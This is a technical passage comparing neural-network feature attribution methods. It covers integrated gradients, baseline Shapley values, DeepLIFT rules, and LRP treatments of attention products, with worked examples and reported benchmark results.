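Additive functions, $f_1(x_1) + \cdots + f_d(x_d)$, pass this test from any baseline because no term contains more than one feature. Both methods give feature $i$ the amount $f_i(x_i) - f_i(b_i)$, however strongly $f_i$ curves. Multilinear functions, such as $x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3$, also pass. They are sums of products in which no feature has a power above one, and expanding them around another baseline never raises a power. A quadratic function contains only squares, which are additive, and products of two features, which are multilinear, so the two methods agree on every quadratic function.

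Quadratics also allow a shortcut. Their gradient changes at a constant rate along the line, so its average equals its value at the midpoint, and both methods reduce to

$$\delta_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\!\left(\frac{x+b}{2}\right).$$

For a quadratic function, multiplying the gradient halfway between the baseline and the input by the difference between them gives exact Shapley values. Gradient × input uses the gradient at the input instead, and it fails even on $f(x) = x^2$. At $x = 3$ with a zero baseline, it gives 18, twice the output.

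For polynomials of degree three or higher, the equality generally fails. It holds for $x_1^3$ and $x_1x_2x_3$, but not for $x_1x_2^2$. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for every pair of baseline and input if and only if the model is the sum of an additive and a multilinear function. For such models, the two methods also agree after averaging over many baselines, since they agree for each one.

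Agreement from one baseline does not guarantee agreement for every pair of baseline and input. Around zero, $x_1^2x_2^2$ has equal exponents, but its expansion around $(1, 1)$ includes $2\delta_1\delta_2^2$, whose exponents are unequal. For one fixed pair, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, found a wider class of functions on which the methods agree. They rescale each feature $x_j$ to a variable $z_j$ that runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The methods then agree on any product such as $h(z_1)h(z_2)$ that applies one function $h$ to every feature in it, and on sums of such products. The features in each product are interchangeable, so both methods give them equal shares. Hama, Mase and Owen call these functions "quite special", because few models treat their features interchangeably. The hiring network does, which is why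 the methods agreed on the applicant $(1, 1)$.

Multilinear functions are common in business accounts. In an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, a firm's spending on an imported good is the quantity times the price times the exchange rate. Between two quarters, the quantity goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each input's change by its slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which sum to 130.5. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which sum to the actual increase of 86.

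The link between the two methods goes back to the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who in 1972 extended any game to a multilinear function. Let each feature $j$ join the coalition independently with probability $p_j$. The expected coalition value is

$$\tilde v(p) = \sum_{S} v(S)\prod_{j\in S}p_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-p_j).$$

As *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) explains, this is the only multilinear function that matches $v$ on every coalition, and integrating its gradient while all the probabilities rise together gives the Shapley value:

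$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \tilde v}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t)\,dt.$$

So the baseline Shapley value is always an integrated gradient of $\tilde v$, which matches the model at the $2^d$ mixtures of input and baseline but may differ from it everywhere in between. In the example with $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ and a zero baseline, the outputs at the four mixtures are 0, 1, 0 and 5, so $\tilde v(p) = p_1 + 4p_1p_2$. Its gradient at $(t, t)$ is $(1 + 4t,\; 4t)$, which integrates to $(3, 2)$.

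Hama and colleagues used this link to speed up cohort Shapley, a variant that needs only a table of past predictions. Its coalition value is the average prediction over the cases that resemble the input on the features in $S$. They extended this value to partial membership, proved that the result is nearly multilinear over most of its domain when there are many features, and integrated its gradient. On particle-collision data with 16 features, the fast version ranked features almost as well as exact cohort Shapley. It also worked on a chemistry problem with 1,024 features, where exact computation is infeasible.

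### Moving all features together or one at a time

The input and the baseline are opposite corners of a box. Integrated gradients moves along the diagonal, changing all the features together. The baseline Shapley value moves along the edges, changing one feature at a time, and averages over all $d!$ routes. On every route, a feature's attribution is the change in output that its own movement causes.

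With two features, one can measure the difference between the methods as an area. The diagonal cuts the rectangle between baseline and input into two triangles. The mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ gives the strength of the interaction at each point, since it measures how fast the slope in one feature changes as the other moves. Let $A$ be its integral over the triangle below the diagonal and $B$ its integral over the triangle above, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and both features above their baseline values. The argument in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* then gives

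$$\phi_2^{\text{Shapley}} - \phi_2^{\text{IG}} = \tfrac12\,(A - B).$$

The methods agree when the amount of interaction is the same on both sides of the diagonal. For a quadratic, the mixed derivative is constant, so $A = B$ on every rectangle. For $x_1x_2^2$, it is $2x_2$, which increases with $x_2$. Between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, this gives $A = 4/3$ and $B = 8/3$, so $x_2$ gets 2/3 less from the Shapley value than from integrated gradients, as in the table.

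In the hiring network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, all the interaction lies on the kink, the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. For the applicant $(1, 1)$ and a zero baseline, the diagonal from baseline to input halves the segment of this line inside the rectangle they span. For the input $(2, 1)$, one third of the segment is below the diagonal and two thirds are above it. Half the difference is 1/6, which is the gap between the second feature's Shapley value (0.5) and its integrated gradient (0.67).

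Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley introduced the diagonal formula in a 1974 book on games with so many players that no single one matters. To show how the formula extends the ordinary Shapley value, Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treat every step as a separate player. As $m$ grows, random orders of the steps stay closer to the diagonal, and for a smooth model the total for each feature approaches integrated gradients. For $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ at $(1, 2)$, the attribution of $x_1$ is $7/3 + 2/(3m)$, which gives 3 with one step, 2.67 with two, 2.4 with ten, and 7/3 in the limit.

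### The axioms that single out each method

Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values are both complete and linear, give zero attribution to features the model ignores, treat interchangeable features alike and do not depend on the features' units. Neither gives a negative attribution if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the only methods that combine this last property with completeness, linearity and zero attribution for ignored features are averages over paths from the baseline to the input on which no feature reverses direction. There are infinitely many such averages, so selecting one requires further axioms.

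Sundararajan and Najmi add demand monotonicity to single out the baseline Shapley value. If the model never decreases in a feature, raising that feature's value must not lower its attribution. Integrated gradients violates this on $f(x) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline, because it gives the whole output to the smaller value. With $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the output from 0.9 to 1, yet the attribution of $x_1$ falls from 0.9 to 0. The Shapley value splits the output equally, so it rises from 0.45 to 0.5. (For the input $(5, 1)$, Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 0.5 each.)

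Proportionality is used to single out integrated gradients. It requires the attributions to be proportional to the feature values if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, the output is 216. Integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. The Shapley value gives 170 and 46, because it splits the terms $3x_1^2x_2 = 75$ and $3x_1x_2^2 = 15$ equally between the features.

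Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published a uniqueness proof for integrated gradients in 2017, and Sundararajan and Najmi published another. Later work found counterexamples and gaps in these proofs, partly because they relied on results about cost sharing. Those results assume that the total cost never falls as demand grows, but a neural network's output can fall as a feature's value rises.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four replacement proofs. The first shows that, among methods that follow a single route without turning back, integrated gradients is the only one that treats interchangeable features alike and does not depend on units. The second keeps proportionality and adds the requirement about negative attributions. The third uses symmetric monotonicity, which requires that if the slope in one feature is nowhere greater than the slope in another, the first feature gets no more attribution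 per unit of distance from the baseline. The Shapley value violates this condition for the cube of the sum. The slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal everywhere, so both features should get the same amount per unit. Integrated gradients gives both 36 per unit, but the Shapley value gives 34 to $x_1$ and 46 to $x_2$.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's fourth proof starts from the monomial rule and requires that the attributions for a function's Taylor approximations converge to those for the function. ReLU networks have kinks and therefore no such Taylor series, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with a smooth curve that approaches it. The attributions then converge to the integrated gradients of the original network unless the line from baseline to input runs along a kink. The line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ runs along the kink of $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The partial derivatives do not exist anywhere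 on that line, so integrated gradients is undefined there, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½.

### Which split is fairer

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the exponent rule with the function $(x_1 - b_1)^{100}(x_2 - b_2)$, evaluated two units from the baseline in both features. The Shapley value divides the output of $2^{101}$ equally between the two features, which they call "naive" given the form of the function. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, because $x_1$ supplies 100 of the 101 factors.

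This argument depends on how someone chose to record the feature. In $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, suppose $x_2$ is the side length of a square, and the data contain its area $u = x_2^2$ instead. The model becomes $x_1 + x_1u$, the input becomes $(1, 4)$, and every prediction stays the same. Integrated gradients changes from $(7/3, 8/3)$ to $(3, 2)$. The Shapley value is $(3, 2)$ either way, because it uses only two values of each feature, so any recoding that preserves their order leaves it unchanged. The exponent of 100 likewise disappears if the data contain the 100th power. Equal shares are also justified in that example because returning either feature to its baseline removes the entire output.

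Proportionality is more convincing when features share a natural unit. If two investors put 5 dollars and 1 dollar into a fund whose return depends only on the total, splitting the return 5 to 1 is hard to dispute. Sundararajan and Najmi find integrated gradients' results "a bit more principled" in their cubic example. They also note that the method's straight path from a black image to a photograph passes through darker versions of the photograph, while the Shapley value evaluates the model on unrealistic mixtures of black and original pixels.

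Neither set of axioms determines the best method for every model. The Shapley value does not depend on how a feature is coded, which is a strong advantage for features in arbitrary units, such as income or its logarithm, but matters less for pixels or sums of money. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, and they note that in cost sharing no method can have all the desirable properties. In their 2023 paper, they also make the choice of method depend on the purpose of the explanation.

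### Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley

*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) introduced a family of methods between integrated gradients and Shapley values, with a step size $m$. Each method puts the $n$ features in random order, cuts the order into groups of $m$, and moves the groups from baseline to input one after another. Within a group, all features move together, and integrated gradients divides the change in output among them. The final attributions are averages over all orders.

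With $m = 1$, each group has one feature, which gets the group's whole change, so the result is the baseline Shapley value. With $m = n$, there is one group and the result is integrated gradients. Intermediate values of $m$ give intermediate splits. For example, suppose the term is $x_1x_2^2$ with a zero baseline, a third feature that the model ignores, and $m = 2$. In one third of the orders, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are in the same group and get shares of 1/3 and 2/3. In the other orders, whichever of the two moves later gets the whole change. The average shares are 4/9 for $x_1$ and 5/9 for $x_2$. The paper proves that every member of the family satisfies eight axioms that integrated gradients and the Shapley value share, including completeness and linearity.

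An image of 28 × 28 pixels has about $3.2 \times 10^{1930}$ possible orders, so the Monte Carlo version, MMBS, samples one at random. For each group, it then picks a random point on the line along which the group moves, computes one gradient there, and multiplies it by the group's distances from the baseline. It averages the results over many draws. The estimate is correct on average, but a finite number of draws can break completeness. For example, when the input to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ moves from −2 to 1, the output rises by 1, but a single draw at −0.5 gives an attribution of 0 because the slope there is zero.

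A small number of groups is enough to come close to the Shapley value. Schut and colleagues tested this on 40 Fashion MNIST images, using 10,000 random orders of single-pixel changes as the reference. With eight or more groups, the squared error relative to the reference was close to zero. With one group, which is integrated gradients, it stayed above 1.1. An attribution map of all zeros would score 1, so integrated gradients estimated the Shapley value less accurately than that map on this network. The monomial rule suggests why eight groups are enough. With eight groups, two given pixels land in the same group only about one time in eight, so the first pixel's share of a term like $\delta_1\delta_2^2$ is about 0.48. Its share is 0.5 under the Shapley value and 0.33 under integrated gradients.

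Grouping features saves a lot of time because each random order needs one gradient per group instead of one network evaluation per feature. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, one order took 696 seconds when changing one feature at a time and 0.23 seconds with eight groups.

Schut et al. also ran a deletion test on about 1,000 images for each of three networks. The test replaces features with baseline values, starting with the highest attributions, and averages the network's output along the way. A low score means the output fell quickly. They used eight groups, 1,024 draws and an all-zeros baseline, which is the mean input because they centered the data.

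| Method | Fashion MNIST network | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBS | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Random order | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

MMBS had the lowest average score on all three networks, ahead of nine configurations of existing methods. However, the deletion test favours Shapley-like methods, because it evaluates the network on the same kind of mixtures of input and baseline that the Shapley value uses. The paper's comparison of baselines on ResNet-50 supports this concern. It paired each of five attribution baselines (black, white, zero, noise and a blurred copy) with each of the same five baselines for the deletion test. MMBS beat integrated gradients in all five cases where the two baselines matched, but integrated gradients scored better in 8 of the 20 where they differed. With black for the attributions and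 white for the test, integrated gradients scored 0.080 and MMBS scored 0.183.

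## DeepLIFT: when layer-by-layer rescaling gives the same result

DeepLIFT works through a network layer by layer, so its agreement with the other methods depends on the network's depth. With one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepLIFT (Rescale) gives the same attributions as integrated gradients. In deeper networks the two methods can disagree.

### The Rescale backward pass

In a network of weighted sums and one-input nonlinear units, the derivative of the output with respect to a feature is a sum over all paths from the feature to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes of the units along it. Ancona and colleagues keep this sum but replace every slope $\sigma'(z)$ with another function $g(z)$:

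$$\frac{\partial^g f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths}}\;\Bigl(\prod_{\text{weights on the path}} w\Bigr)\Bigl(\prod_{\text{units on the path}} g(z)\Bigr).$$

Setting $g$ to the true slope gives the ordinary gradient. Setting it to the rescaled slope, which is the unit's average slope between its baseline value $z^b$ and its value $z$ at the input, gives DeepLIFT (Rescale). For a ReLU, this average is the fraction of the interval that lies above zero, so a unit that goes from −1 to 3 has an average slope of ¾. A third choice, $g(z) = \sigma(z)/z$, gives the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This older method passes the output backwards through the layers, and each unit divides what it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.

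The two-layer network

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1) - 1\bigr)$$

shows the procedure. For the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 2)$, the steps are:

1. Run the network on the baseline. The two first-layer units receive 0 and −1 and both output 0. The last unit receives −1 and outputs 0.
2. Run it on the input. All three units receive 1 and output 1.
3. Compute the average slopes. They are 1 and ½ for the first-layer units and ½ for the last unit.
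4. Multiply along the paths. The multiplier is 1 × ½ = ½ for $x_1$ and ½ × ½ = ¼ for $x_2$.
5. Multiply by the distances from the baseline, 1 and 2. Each feature gets an attribution of ½.

### One hidden layer

Now take a network with one hidden layer and a linear output,

$$f(x) = c + \sum_k v_k\,\sigma(z_k), \qquad z_k = w_k\cdot x + a_k.$$

On the straight line from baseline to input, each $z_k$ moves at constant speed from $z_k^b$ to $z_k$, because it is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The average slope of unit $k$ along the line is therefore

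$$\int_0^1 \sigma'\bigl(z_k^b + \alpha(z_k - z_k^b)\bigr)\,d\alpha = \frac{\sigma(z_k) - \sigma(z_k^b)}{z_k - z_k^b}.$$

Integrated gradients uses the left side and DeepLIFT uses the right. Both methods then multiply by $v_k w_{ki}$, sum over the units and multiply by $x_i - b_i$, so they agree for every feature and every baseline, including the mean. If $z_k$ equals $z_k^b$, both use the slope of the activation function at that point. The only exception is a ReLU whose input stays at zero along the whole line, where integrated gradients may be undefined.

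The proof holds for any number of units and any biases, and for sigmoid and tanh units as well as ReLUs. It also holds when the features have direct linear connections to the output. Because the identity holds for each baseline separately, DeepSHAP also equals expected gradients in these networks.

It does not extend to Shapley values, which differed from both methods on the hiring network at $(2, 1)$, even though that network has only one hidden unit.

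A classifier often applies a sigmoid to its last weighted sum, which adds another nonlinear layer. Explaining the logit, the sigmoid's input, restores the linear output. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the logit for a different reason, which is that contributions to the sigmoid's output can be misleading. For example, suppose the output is a sigmoid of $x_1 + x_2$ and the baseline is zero. At $(50, 0)$ the contributions are 0.5 and 0. At $(100, 100)$ they are 0.25 each, so the first feature's contribution has halved although its value has doubled.

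### Why deeper networks differ

In the two-layer network, integrated gradients moves the features together, so that $x_1 = \alpha$ and $x_2 = 2\alpha$. The last unit stays off until $\alpha = 2/3$. Both partial derivatives are 1 over the remaining third of the path, so the attributions are 1 × ⅓ = ⅓ and 2 × ⅓ = ⅔. DeepLIFT gives ½ each.

The difference comes from the path the hidden values take. As the features move along a straight line, the outputs of the first layer go from $(0, 0)$ to $(½, 0)$ and then turn towards $(1, 1)$, because the second unit only switches on halfway. DeepLIFT uses only the endpoints of this path and treats it as straight, so the two hidden outputs appear to rise equally and get equal credit. On the actual path, the second output supplies two thirds of the rise that takes place after the last unit has switched on.

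*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves in general that the Rescale rule matches integrated gradients at each layer, and so describes DeepLIFT as "layerwise Integrated Gradients". Each layer's integral follows a straight line from that layer's baseline input to its actual input. These lines may not match the path that the layers' inputs take when the network's input moves in a straight line.

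For the input $(1, 2)$, DeepLIFT matches the baseline Shapley value. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so whichever changes last adds 1, and each feature's Shapley value is ½. The two methods match because both hidden outputs happen to rise by 1, which makes them interchangeable as inputs to the last unit. At $(2, 2)$, the hidden outputs rise by 2 and 1, and the three complete methods all give different attributions.

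| Method | Input $(1, 2)$, output 1 | Input $(2, 2)$, output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | ⅓, ⅔ | 1, 1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | ½, ½ | 4/3, 2/3 |
| Baseline Shapley value | ½, ½ | 3/2, 1/2 |
| Gradient × input | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |

The usual explanation for the disagreement is that the chain rule fails for average slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues write this failure as an inequality,

$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta g} \neq \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h}\cdot\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta g},$$

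where $\Delta$ is the change from baseline to input. For single numbers, however, $\Delta h$ cancels and the two sides are equal. A chain of units with one input each therefore causes no error, however long it is. The chain rule fails when a unit has several inputs that change at different times, because DeepLIFT applies the same average slope to all of them.

Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT (Rescale) converges to integrated gradients for small changes in the input. One can therefore correct DeepLIFT's error by cutting the line from baseline to input into short pieces and adding up their attributions. In the example, cutting the line at $(½, 1)$ and $(⅔, 4/3)$, where units switch on, is enough. The first two pieces contribute nothing, and the last contributes $(⅓, ⅔)$, which equals the integrated gradients result. If no unit switches between baseline and input, as in bias-free ReLU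 networks with a zero baseline, a single piece is enough.

### RevealCancel

Shrikumar and her co-authors designed their second rule, RevealCancel, for inputs that cancel each other out. Their example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which a network can compute as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. For the input $(3, 1)$ and a zero baseline, the ReLU goes from 0 to 2 with an average slope of 1. The Rescale rule gives $x_1$ 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and gives $x_2$ the entire output of 1. Integrated gradients gives the same result because the network has only one hidden layer. Yet both features matter, because setting either to zero would reduce the output to zero.

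RevealCancel sorts a unit's incoming changes by sign. Let $\Delta^+$ be the sum of the positive contributions to the unit's input and $\Delta^-$ the sum of the negative ones. The positive group receives

$$\tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(z^b + \Delta^+) - \sigma(z^b)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(z^b + \Delta^+ + \Delta^-) - \sigma(z^b + \Delta^-)\bigr].$$

This is the average of the positive group's effect when it is added first and its effect when it is added second, which is its Shapley value in a two-player game. Swapping the signs gives the negative group's share. Each group's share is then divided among its members in proportion to their contributions.

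In the example, $\Delta^+ = 3$ and $\Delta^- = -1$. The positive group adds 3 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so it receives the average, 2.5. The negative group adds 0 or −1, so it receives −0.5. Applying the minus sign in front of the ReLU and adding the direct connection's contribution gives each feature an attribution of ½, which is also its baseline Shapley value.

RevealCancel helps only when contributions have opposite signs. In the hiring network at $(2, 1)$, both contributions are positive, so they fall in the same group and the rule gives the same 1.33 and 0.67 as Rescale.

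RevealCancel can also give credit when the output has not changed. Suppose a ReLU with a bias of −1 receives contributions of 2 and −1.5, so that its input rises from −1 to −0.5 and its output stays at 0. Rescale gives both contributions zero. RevealCancel gives them ½ and −½, because the positive one would have activated the unit by itself. These are the correct Shapley values, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that small changes below a unit's threshold may be noise, in which case the zeros are preferable.

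In the DeepLIFT experiments, RevealCancel worked better than Rescale on some layers and worse on others. On MNIST, the test was to turn one digit into another by erasing up to 157 pixels, 20% of the image. RevealCancel identified the pixels to erase better than the other backpropagation methods, and switching layers to Rescale made the results worse. In simulated DNA, a network had to detect whether two short patterns appeared together in a sequence. Rescale, integrated gradients and gradient × input sometimes missed one of the patterns. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this, but the results were less noisy when the convolutional layers, which detect the individual patterns, kept Rescale.

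Software often offers only the simpler rule. Captum's *DeepLift*, an implementation for the PyTorch library, supports Rescale but not RevealCancel.

### Both rules as approximate Shapley values

In their paper on series of models, Chen and colleagues place the Rescale and RevealCancel rules in one family. For a nonlinear unit applied to a weighted sum, they split the inputs into $K$ groups, compute the exact Shapley value of each group as if it were a single player, and divide that value linearly among the group's members. Rescale uses one group, which receives the unit's whole change in output. RevealCancel uses two groups, one for positive contributions and one for negative contributions.

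More groups give a better approximation for the unit, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with $K$. If every input has its own group, the result is the unit's exact Shapley values. For the hiring network at $(2, 1)$, two groups of one feature each would give 1.5 and 0.5.

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), the workshop version of that paper, distinguishes the two rules by what each explains exactly. Rescale exactly explains the nonlinear function alone, which is easy because the function has only one input, and then passes the result back through the weighted sum. RevealCancel exactly explains the nonlinear function and the grouped sum together.

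Chen and colleagues also extend Rescale beyond neural networks. For example, a bank's loan model may use a credit score from another company's model. Each company can compute attributions for its own model. The method then divides the bank's attribution for the score among the credit model's input features, in proportion to their attributions in that model. Every stage preserves completeness. The final attributions are exact interventional SHAP values if all the models are linear, but in general they are biased estimates, which Chen and colleagues accept in exchange for speed.

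### Two networks that compute the same function

Integrated gradients and Shapley values depend only on a network's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function always get the same attributions. By the identity above, this also holds for DeepLIFT (Rescale) if both networks have one hidden layer and a linear output, except on lines that run along a kink. It is not guaranteed for networks with more layers.

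A pair of networks in the style of Sundararajan and colleagues' counterexample shows the effect:

$$A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1\bigr),$$
$$B(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The two networks differ only in where they subtract 1. If $x_1$ is below 1, both output 0, and otherwise both output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. Each network's output rises from 0 at the zero baseline to 1 at the input $(3, 1)$.

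In network $A$, the first-layer units have an average slope of 1 and the last unit, which goes from −1 to 1, has an average slope of ½, so DeepLIFT gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. In network $B$, the first unit goes from −1 to 2 and has an average slope of ⅔, while the last unit goes from 0 to 1 and has an average slope of 1, so DeepLIFT gives 2 and −1. Integrated gradients, the baseline Shapley value and RevealCancel all give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. RevealCancel does so because each group contains only one feature here.

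Chance differences in training may determine a network's wiring, so a loan applicant could receive different explanations from two models whose outputs match for every applicant. Some dependence on the wiring is less of a problem for a researcher who wants to know how a particular network computes its output.

### Products and attention

The modified chain rule does not cover products of hidden values, so DeepLIFT loses completeness in networks that contain them. In the earlier example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, both factors and the output rise from 0 to 1 between $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$. The factors' average slopes are ½ and 1. The product's ordinary derivative with respect to each factor is the value of the other factor, which is 1. DeepLIFT therefore gives $x_1$ an attribution of 2 × ½ × 1 = 1 and $x_2$ an attribution of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, which add up to twice the output.

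To correct this, one can write out the change in a product $ab$ with baseline values $a^0$ and $b^0$:

$$\Delta(ab) = b^0\,\Delta a + a^0\,\Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

The first term is the effect of $a$ alone, the second is the effect of $b$ alone, and the last is their joint effect. With a zero baseline, the joint effect is the entire change, and the ordinary derivatives count it twice. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) assigns half of it to each factor. The multiplier for $a$ becomes $b^0 + \tfrac12\Delta b$, the value of $b$ halfway between baseline and input. This is the midpoint rule for quadratic functions, so for the product by itself it gives both the integrated gradients and the Shapley values.

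Another option is to freeze one factor, treating it as a constant in the backward pass. All the credit then goes to the other factor.

| Treatment of the product | $x_1$, $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT with ordinary derivatives at the product | 1, 1 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT with the joint effect split equally | ½, ½ | 1 |
| DeepLIFT with the first factor frozen | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ¾, ¼ | 1 |
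| Baseline Shapley value | ½, ½ | 1 |

PyHealth, a library for health-care models, applies Rescale slopes only to elementwise activation functions and uses ordinary gradients for everything else. This is exact for linear layers but wrong for products, so an attribution can depend on how a programmer writes a formula. With a zero baseline and $x = 3$, a program that rescales the square function gives $x^2$ an attribution of 9. If the code has $x \cdot x$ instead and the program uses ordinary gradients for the product, the attribution is 18.

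Products are central to transformers, the networks behind current language models. An attention layer multiplies vectors called queries and keys to score how relevant each position in the text is to another. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the layer multiplies these weights by a third set of vectors, the values. Many transformers also have gated layers, which multiply two functions of the same input. Most of the recent backward rules for these products come from the LRP family.

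Several rules freeze the attention weights and send all the credit through the values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this the "signal-take-all" rule and shows that gradient × input can implement it by blocking the gradient through the weights. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) also routes credit only through the values. On a vision transformer, the method's localization score fell from 0.711 to 0.624 with ordinary gradients through the whole attention block.

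*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) combines freezing with equal splitting in a method called RelP. RelP freezes the attention weights and the normalization factors, which leaves those layers linear. In the gated layers, it freezes only part of the activation function, so a product of two linear functions remains. Gradient × input would count this product twice, so RelP halves the gradient there. This half rule is the equal split for a zero baseline, where the multiplier $b^0 + \tfrac12\Delta b$ reduces to $\tfrac12 b$. The paper uses RelP to find circuits, small sets of neurons that account for a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost every setting, with one backward pass instead of ten.

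Other rules also divide the credit equally in attention layers. AttnLRP (2024) gives half to the attention weights and half to the values. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax and divides it again between queries and keys. *HiLRP* (2026) also splits products evenly, but it freezes gates and the softmax denominator.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in repeated equal splitting, which is that the attributions can depend on how the network groups its multiplications. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the final product gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the pair, so the features get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. Both integrated gradients and the Shapley value give 8 to each feature from a zero baseline. Each split is an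 exact Shapley calculation, but combining the splits does not give the Shapley values for the network.

You et al. then compared AttnLRP with a rule that freezes the attention weights, using BERT, an older language model, on two sets of reviews. Freezing produced attributions that better matched the effect of removing individual words, mainly because of the middle and later layers. AttnLRP can be better in earlier layers, and it scores higher on tests that insert or delete words in order of attribution. Freezing also gives no credit to a word that matters only because it directs attention to another word.

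Kakati and Puhan avoid the grouping problem for products of three factors in VMamba, an image model that repeatedly multiplies a step size, an input matrix and a feature value. Their rule splits each joint effect of two factors in half and the joint effect of all three into thirds, which gives 8, 8 and 8 in the example above. The rule gives the exact Shapley values of the product, which also equal the average over the three possible groupings. They state that the explanation of the whole network is not a Shapley attribution, because the errors from chaining layers remain.

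Their method also keeps DeepLIFT's baseline, whereas LRP distributes the whole output $f(x)$. This matters when the baseline is the mean input, because hidden values are then rarely zero at the baseline. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and a value from 2 to 3, so their product rises by 1.4, from 1 to 2.4. Freezing the weight at 0.8 attributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to the value and nothing to the weight. The equal split gives 0.75 to the weight and 0.65 to the value, which sum to 1.4.

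## ReLU networks: when the network acts as one linear model

A network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so it acts as one linear model within any region of inputs where the same units are active. The linear identity then applies to any method that evaluates the network only within one such region. Gradient-based methods meet this condition more easily than the Shapley value does.

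### Activation regions

Suppose each hidden layer $l$ multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, adds a bias vector and applies a ReLU to every entry. The output layer, $L+1$, is linear. An input's activation pattern is the list of hidden units whose ReLUs receive a positive number. All inputs with the same pattern form an activation region.

Let $D^{(l)}$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit in layer $l$ and a 0 for every inactive one. Inside a region these matrices are fixed, and multiplying by $D^{(l)}$ does the same as applying the ReLUs. The whole network therefore reduces to

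$$f(x) = w\cdot x + c, \qquad w = W^{(L+1)}D^{(L)}W^{(L)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)},$$

where the constant $c$ collects the biases that reach the output through active units. The local weights $w$ are the gradient at $x$, so one backward pass computes them. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, extend this formula to graph and convolutional networks.

Activation regions are convex, meaning that a region containing two points also contains the line segment between them. Each first-layer unit is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. Among inputs with the same first-layer pattern, the second-layer units also receive weighted sums of the features, so they add more flat boundaries, and the same holds for each later layer. Each region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex.

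Villani and Schoots (2023), in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, give an example with two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. The units' boundaries are two lines through the origin, which cut the plane into four wedges. If the network outputs the sum of the two units, it computes $x_1 + 2x_2$ where both are active, $x_1 + x_2$ where only the first is, $x_2$ where only the second is, and 0 elsewhere.

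Listing all regions of a network quickly becomes infeasible, since $n$ units have up to $2^n$ patterns. With six units in the first hidden layer and five in the second, Villani and Schoots's program took about 100 seconds. To explain one prediction, however, we need only the region containing its input.

### When the gradient-based methods agree

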